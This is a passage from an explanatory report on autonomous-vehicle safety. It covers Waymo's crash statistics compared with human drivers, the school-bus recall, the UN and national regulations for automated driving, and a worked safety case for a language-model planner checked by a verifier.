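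Crash rates for automated vehicles and human drivers are difficult to compare because the two groups report different kinds of crashes. Automated-driving companies had to report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Human drivers usually report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 in damage, and they leave over half of all crashes unreported.

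Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from all companies and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then removed those that happened off public roads, with a person driving, or without a real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They counted the 159 incidents for which they answered "yes" or "maybe", 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver.

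| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the comparison rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 75%. Both rates exclude motorways. The two crashes in Austin are too few to draw a conclusion about that city.

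The confidence interval does not cover errors in the researchers' judgement about which incidents to count. Had they counted all 372 reports from driverless Waymo cars, the rate would have been 83% higher than that of human drivers. But the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 incidents they left out, which seems unlikely.

In Teoh and colleagues' cross-check, the federal records showed police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. Applied to all 736 incidents, these shares give about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted, although they see the cross-check as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. The same shares would give driverless Waymo cars about 83 crashes and a rate 59% below that of human drivers, which is a smaller advantage than their count gives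 but still a large one.

In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. This bears on the worry that a cautious car, which brakes whenever it is in doubt, will be hit from behind. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did. There were only three cyclist crashes, too few for a useful comparison.

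Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

Teoh and colleagues also criticise the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so Waymo is the only one whose crash rate anyone can calculate. The researchers counted 41 driverless crashes for Cruise, a former competitor, over an unknown distance. The records contain duplicates and redacted descriptions, and do not separate remote driving from remote advice. The researchers read every description, which they say will be unsustainable as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, which should remove many trivial incidents.

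### Waymo's figures by severity

The IIHS data end in December 2024. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 on its safety page, more than five times as many as the IIHS data cover, and compares them with human driving on surface streets in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
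| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The most important row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Although three is a small count, its upper 95% limit is 8.8, which would still be 85% below the benchmark. The objection about empty cars applies less to the airbag figures, because an airbag fires whether or not anyone is sitting behind it.

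The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most. This makes little difference in Phoenix, where Waymo's benchmark of 1.95 almost exactly matches the IIHS figure after the same correction for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, but the corrected IIHS figure is 1.87. Compared with the IIHS figure, Waymo's injury rate there would be 64% lower instead of 90%.

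Most of this discrepancy probably arises because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drives mainly in the dense city, where people crash more often. Waymo's benchmark therefore fits its streets better, but much of the San Francisco result depends on the weighting. Waymo has published the method in peer-reviewed papers and made the data available for download, so others can test the method. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

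### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are too rare for the same treatment. By the formula for clean records, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet has fewer than r deaths per mile takes a distance without a death of

$$m=\frac{\ln 20}{r}=\frac{3.0}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}.$$

The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is the American average for 2013. The calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for RAND, a policy research institute, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same result. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years to cover the required distance. If one death occurs, that distance rises to about 435 million miles.

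Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to the first figure, but they don't yet support the claim. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category and doesn't report them separately, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistical comparison. The national average is also the wrong benchmark for city streets. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time. The absence of fatal crashes in Waymo's record through the end of 2024 is therefore weak evidence that it is safer than human drivers.

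Showing that a fleet is *better* than human drivers takes longer if the improvement is small. Suppose the true rate is 20% below average, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Over a distance m, the number of deaths varies by about the square root of its expected value. The shortfall of 0.218 per 100 million miles must exceed 1.645 of these standard deviations for 95% confidence, which gives

$$m=\frac{1.645^2\times0.872}{0.218^2}\times10^{8}\approx 5\ \text{billion miles}.$$

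*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites this figure from RAND and Mobileye's estimate of 30 billion miles for a 99.9% improvement. It objects that such models use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters most for large improvements. For an 80% reduction, the same formula gives only 78 million miles, in which the safer fleet would average 0.17 deaths. But a fleet of average human drivers would have no deaths over that distance more than 40% of the time.

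Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of miles with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results are useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but they cannot reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

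### Why the credit does not go to the language model

The crash record reflects the combined effect of lidar, radar and cameras, detailed maps, a planner, the validation layer, staff who remotely answer queries from the cars, and Waymo's choice of where to drive. Any of these could account for much of the result. The IIHS data end almost a year before Waymo described its driving VLM in December 2025, so some or all of the miles they cover may predate the model.

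Rare successes by the VLM would barely change Waymo's crash rate, just as they would barely change Alpamayo's average scores. If the VLM's hints matter once in a million miles, they could not explain a gap of almost three crashes per million miles. Waymo could measure their effect by replaying the rare scenes where they might matter, with and without the hints, but it has published no such comparison.

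For the same reason, Waymo's crash record does not apply to Mobileye or to any other company that runs a language model beside a checked planner. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the Waymo cars they studied. Cruise also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and in 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operation that October.

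Software updates weaken the record further. The formula for 275 million miles assumes one unchanging system, but Waymo pools the miles driven by all its releases. Tsui's figure of just over 170 million miles by December 2025 implies that the fleet drove nearly four million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At that pace, one version would need about 70 weeks to reach 275 million. A version used for eleven weeks would cover some 43 million miles. Even if it had no fatal crashes, its record would still be compatible with a rate of up to seven deaths per 100 million miles, more than six times the national average.

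Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence about safety after it, because most of the system usually stays the same. But retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in scenes unrelated to the reason for retraining. Waymo tests each release before deployment, and the safety case covers how such tests can support approval.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until passengers have finished boarding. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened the investigation *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) after a media report. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA on 10 December, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its arm.

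The recall covers software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. It affected 3,067 vehicles, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that all of them had the new software by 17 November. Good Morning America reported at least 19 cases in Austin since the start of the school year, with no known injuries.

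A collision check can miss this fault. Suppose a car drives past the bus at 5 m/s with nobody in view. Its path is clear, so the trajectory passes the check. A child then steps out from in front of the bus, three metres ahead of the car. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 3.6 metres to stop. A stricter verifier could assume that a child may be hidden there and slow the car to a crawl, but the law requires the car to remain stopped even if no child is near.

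A traffic-law check could enforce that if it includes the school-bus rule and receives the right information about the lights and the arm. Waymo wrote in an August 2026 post that its validation layer checks traffic laws, but did not explain there whether the layer already did so in autumn 2025, lacked this rule, or misjudged when the bus had finished. Designers want a VLM for tasks like reading a bus's signals, but Waymo's accounts of its driving VLM do not mention school buses.

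The update may not have fully solved the problem. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining the earlier cases and an incident with an Austin school bus on 12 January, eight weeks after the last car received the new software.

Other recalls concern different faults. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles that could collide with a fixed object. A working collision check should prevent that if the barrier is in its data. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and is closer to the school-bus case, because vehicles are forbidden to enter a closed lane even when it is empty.

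The 19 reported bus violations would not appear in a crash rate if the cars hit nothing. They also do not give a violation rate, because the number of stopped buses the cars met is missing. There is also no figure for human drivers on the same streets. Bus cameras like those that recorded the Austin cases could supply both numbers.

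## The safety case: what standards and regulators ask for

A recall corrects a fault once cars are on the road, but approval comes earlier. A new system may by then have driven few or no miles without a person at the wheel, so the authority cannot rely on a crash record. The international rules that governments voted for in June 2026 rely heavily on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The carmaker writes the argument, and the authority looks for weaknesses in it.

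### UN Regulation No. 185

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the two sets are identical, and there are two because governments belong to different treaties. The 62 parties to a 1958 treaty recognise each other's approvals, so a carmaker with approval in one country can sell the car in the others. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that treaty and voted under a 1998 treaty, which has no such recognition.

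The version under the 1998 Agreement, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, does not bind carmakers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory should start adding all or part of the text to its own rules after the vote, and must give its reasons in writing if it cannot.

UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 Agreement, will be binding in the countries that apply it, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, which means at least 13. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. The regulation should enter into force around 30 January 2027.

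The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and two classes of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of vehicle regulations. To be covered, a system must be able to perform the whole driving task within its operational design domain. The regulation therefore includes driverless taxis and Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. It excludes Level 2 systems such as the one in the Mercedes CLA, so a language model used only for driver assistance needs no safety case under this regulation.

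The central principle, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises it, is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The law firm analysis Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the GTR draft set no single performance figure for this. The carmaker has four main duties, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes:

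- It must run a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, deciding on releases and learning from incidents throughout the system's life. Auditors examine the company as well as the car.
- It must submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which the authority or its assessor reviews.
- It must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible. A simulator that pauses until the language model has answered, as in most of the studies above, could not support a claim about delay.
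- It must monitor cars in service and report significant safety events.

Monitoring is more useful if it gives a warning before anyone is hurt. In a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the European Commission tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A carmaker could also track how often the verifier rejects a language-model planner's proposals. A sudden rise after an update would be a reason to withdraw it.

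The rules are still developing. A British paper from September 2026 points out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them. In November, the World Forum received a guidance document that covers the structure of the safety case, among other topics. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029.

### The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and China

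| | Main rules for automated driving | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; a 2025 government timetable put full implementation in the second half of 2027 |
| United States | Voluntary federal guidance | Under revision, with comments open until 31 July 2027 |
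| China | Mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 for Levels 3 and 4 | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028 |

The EU rules, available on EUR-Lex, already cover safety management, traffic scenarios, simulation and the data that carmakers must report from cars in use. According to Inside Global Tech, the EU is likely to add Regulation 185 soon after the regulation is adopted. The British act sets nearly the same standard as the UN text, that of careful and competent human drivers.

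In the United States, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls, as it did with Waymo and the school buses. The revised guidance may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, but companies will not have to follow them.

China is adding to the shared text. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry wanted more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. One requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lane as part of its minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver fails to take over. A fail-safe manoeuvre that can only brake in lane would probably not meet this requirement.

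Published summaries of these UN, EU, British, American and Chinese rules do not mention language models by name. The rules apply to the driving system as a whole, which Siddartha Khastgir calls a technology-neutral approach in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). During the drafting, in December 2025, associations of carmakers and suppliers submitted a clarification of a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. The EU's separate AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, including large language models, but leaves vehicle requirements to type-approval law.

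The closest the UN work has come to planners like Alpamayo is a Japanese proposal, from October 2026, to discuss whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own. In these systems, a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Japan is concerned that nobody can easily see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

### What four standards contribute

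The regulations set out what a carmaker must demonstrate, and industry standards offer methods for doing it.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electronics and software, such as a memory error that deletes a lorry from the object list. Engineers rate each hazard by how serious the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily people could prevent the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous development and testing. Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management. A driverless car that swerves into oncoming traffic would get a D, because the crash could kill, oncoming traffic is common, and nobody in the car can intervene. An attentive safety driver could lower the rating.

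A language model can hallucinate a gap in traffic even when all the hardware and code work as designed. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from the limits of the intended function or from foreseeable misuse. Developers look for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun or a stop sign on a billboard, and then change the system or restrict where it may drive. They also have to search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. According to *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), the standard includes an annex on machine learning.

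ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both approaches to AI components. It treats data as part of the engineering, so developers specify what the training and test data must cover, check that the data cover it, and track changes. They must then argue that the remaining errors are acceptable.

UL 4600 concerns the safety case as a whole. It lists topics that the case must either address or show to be inapplicable. It requires an independent assessment but sets no pass mark for driving. Under the standard, developers should also keep testing their assumptions after launch. If a safety case assumes that other cars never brake harder than 10 m/s², the developer should look for cars that brake harder.

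### Where a language model fits badly

ISO 26262 expects engineers to trace safety-related software back to requirements and to test each requirement. They can do this for a rule such as "keep ten metres from the vehicle ahead", but they cannot write a complete specification for a language model, because they want it to handle scenes they did not foresee. Counting how many branches of the code the tests have run, a common measure of test quality in ordinary software, is also of little use. A neural network performs much the same calculations for every image, so one image can run nearly all the code without showing how the model will handle the next.

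Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when a model can answer the same scene differently each time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain scene once in 50 attempts on average. It would pass a single test 98% of the time, and engineers would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer. Making the model always choose its most likely next word gives repeatable tests, but a slightly different camera image could still change the answer.

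Remote updates can make earlier tests obsolete. If the model runs in the cloud, as in the Purdue trial, its provider could replace it without touching the car. Governments and carmakers have not settled how to treat new versions. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' representative agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to approval must itself be approved. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities supervise the company's processes for data, testing and changes instead of approving each model update again. This would let carmakers correct mistakes faster, but an authority might not see a harmful update before it reached the cars.

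Most language models also come from suppliers that do not disclose all their training data. A carmaker that builds on such a model cannot show which driving situations the data covered, as ISO/PAS 8800 would call for. It also cannot rule out that the test scenes were in the training data, in which case good results may reflect memorisation. A British paper on approving driving systems separately from the car lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties.

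### A worked safety case

A language model in a driverless car on a motorway might choose a manoeuvre from a fixed list every two seconds, which a conventional planner then turns into a trajectory. A verifier checks the trajectory against set-based predictions, and the car always has a fail-safe manoeuvre ready. The main claim of the safety case is that the car never carries out a proposal from the language model unchecked.

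Engineers can support this claim by inspecting every connection between the model and the steering and brakes, then sending dangerous commands through each one to see whether the verifier stops them. The claim fails if the model can affect the car by another route. In Baumann and colleagues' design, for example, the model could change the constraints of the controller meant to keep the car safe.

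A check is worth only as much as the conditions under which it works, so the main claim needs six supporting claims.

**The verifier is correct.** It must reject every trajectory that breaks its conditions, and those conditions must rule out a collision under the stated assumptions. A machine-checked proof would support this claim, along with tests on trajectories that engineers know to be unsafe. The proof has to cover the conditions as well as the code, because even a flawless implementation of the constraint that Wang and colleagues printed would be unsafe. A single unsafe trajectory that the verifier accepts under the stated assumptions would disprove the claim.

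**Perception and predictions hold.** The object list must include everything the car could hit, and other road users must stay within the predicted limits. The evidence would be miss rates for each type of object, distance and weather, plus measurements of how hard drivers brake and swerve on the roads where the car will operate. By the formula for clean records, showing that the car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. The claim would fail if the detector regularly overlooked some kind of object. If the planner and verifier share that detector, as could happen in AutoAgent0, both would miss the object.

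**The verifier finishes in time.** SanDRA's short average checking time is weak evidence for this claim, because one slow check can be enough to cause a crash. Engineers need an upper limit on the checking time that holds on the car's own computer while all its other software is running. If the car treats a missing result as a rejection, a late check leads to braking. The claim fails if the car can start a manoeuvre on an outdated approval.

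**A fail-safe manoeuvre always exists.** A proof by induction like SanDRA's would support this claim. Track tests must also show that the car can carry out the fail-safe plan on wet roads, with worn tyres and after a sensor failure. Suppose the verifier assumes braking at 6 m/s², which stops a car from 25 m/s in 52 metres. If the wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 78 metres and could hit a queue of traffic that the plan expected it to stop behind. The claim would then not hold until the designers lowered the assumed braking or excluded such weather.

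**Frequent fail-safe braking creates no new hazard.** The developer needs to know how often the car brakes in real traffic and how drivers behind respond, including inattentive ones. If the car makes one emergency stop every 100 km and one stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end collision, there is one such collision per million kilometres. A stop every kilometre would raise that to 100 collisions per million kilometres. Where the car stops also matters, because a stationary car in a tunnel or just beyond a bend can cause a crash minutes later. Either a high braking rate or repeated stops in such places could defeat the claim.

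**Updates are retested.** The evidence would be a record of which version each car runs, with that version's test results. If only the language model changes, the proof of the verifier still holds, because it doesn't depend on which manoeuvres the model proposes. The developer still has to repeat the timing tests if the new model shares a computer with the verifier, and measure the braking rate again because the verifier may reject more of the new model's manoeuvres. A change to the perception network requires much more work, since both the object list and the predictions depend on it. The claim would be false if an update reached the cars before its tests were complete.

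The uncertainties add up. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on language-model agents in general, combine separate guarantees with a standard bound. If each claim i holds with probability p_i, then

$$P(\text{all claims hold})\ \ge\ 1-\sum_i(1-p_i).$$

This bound holds even if the claims tend to fail together. If the claim about connections and the six supporting claims each hold with 99% probability, the bound is 93%. An assessor should therefore look first at the weakest claim. In most of these designs that is probably perception, because a mathematical proof cannot show that a camera will detect a cyclist.

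### Can the language model have a lower integrity requirement?

Many designers hope that the verifier will spare them from developing the language model to the highest standard. ISO 26262 gives them a basis for this because it allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between independent components. In one permitted division for an ASIL D hazard, one component must meet level D in full, while the other needs only ordinary quality management. The verifier would have to meet level D, and the language model could remain unpredictable.

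One reason for this division is that nobody knows how to develop a language model to level D, since there is no complete specification to develop it against. A verifier is much smaller and works from stated equations, and it may be possible to prove it correct. The division also makes it easier for the carmaker to replace the language model when a better one appears.

However, the division requires the verifier to be extremely reliable. ISO 26262 uses a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for random hardware failures at level D. It sets no such target for software, but the figure can serve as a benchmark. Suppose the language model makes a dangerous proposal once every 100 hours. If the verifier misses one in a thousand, a dangerous proposal gets through once every 100,000 hours, which is a thousand times the target rate. To meet the target, the verifier could miss only one in a million. Engineers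 could test that offline with millions of artificial trajectories, but the test would assume that the object list is correct.

The two components must also be independent. If they share a computer, the language model can delay the verifier, much as other software delayed Alpamayo in the Wisconsin van. Giving the verifier its own hardware or guaranteed computing time would prevent this.

Shared perception is harder to avoid. A level D verifier needs an object list of matching quality, and in most cars neural networks produce that list too. The strictest requirement therefore moves from the language model to perception. This is still progress, because engineers can specify perception much better. They can require the car to detect any object taller than 20 centimetres within 80 metres, and they can compare lidar, radar and cameras. Nobody can write a similar requirement for sound judgement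 in traffic.

### Legal and social errors

The argument for a lower requirement covers only the hazards the verifier can detect. A collision check can miss illegal driving, such as passing a stopped school bus. Regulation 185 requires cars to obey traffic law, so a safety case limited to collisions would not satisfy the regulation.

Bensalem and colleagues make this objection in general form. They argue that no single check can certify that a plan follows the rules, that the system is approved for the current conditions, and that the motion is physically safe, because the information needed for each judgement becomes available at a different stage. They therefore propose three separate checks. In a car, the first would test the chosen manoeuvre against traffic law and the passenger's request, the second would test whether the road and weather are within the operational design domain, and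 the third would be a verifier like SanDRA's. Their argument is theoretical, and they list several unsolved problems, including how to estimate failure rates when successive events are not independent.

Designers can put many traffic laws into the verifier, as Lin and colleagues did with three. This works if the law is precise and the relevant facts come from a map or a reliable detector. Rules against social errors are harder to write. A car that edges towards an elderly pedestrian on a crossing may frighten the person into stepping back without breaking any distance limit.

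The most difficult hazards are those that only the language model can recognise, such as a police officer's signal to stop. For these, the language model is the safety component, and under ISO 26262's logic it needs whatever integrity level the hazard calls for, even if there is a verifier elsewhere in the car.

One partial remedy is to let the model's interpretation of a scene make the car more cautious but never less. If the model detects an officer waving the car through a red light, the car stays where it is until a remote operator confirms the gesture. This protects against the model wrongly detecting permission to go, but not against it missing a signal to stop, for which the car would need a separate gesture detector supported by its own evidence. The remedy also depends on the remote operator responding. If nobody does, the car avoids a collision by waiting at the light but may block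 an ambulance for which the officer was clearing the junction. A British paper from October 2026 suggests that the UN group may need rules for how a car should behave when remote support does not arrive.
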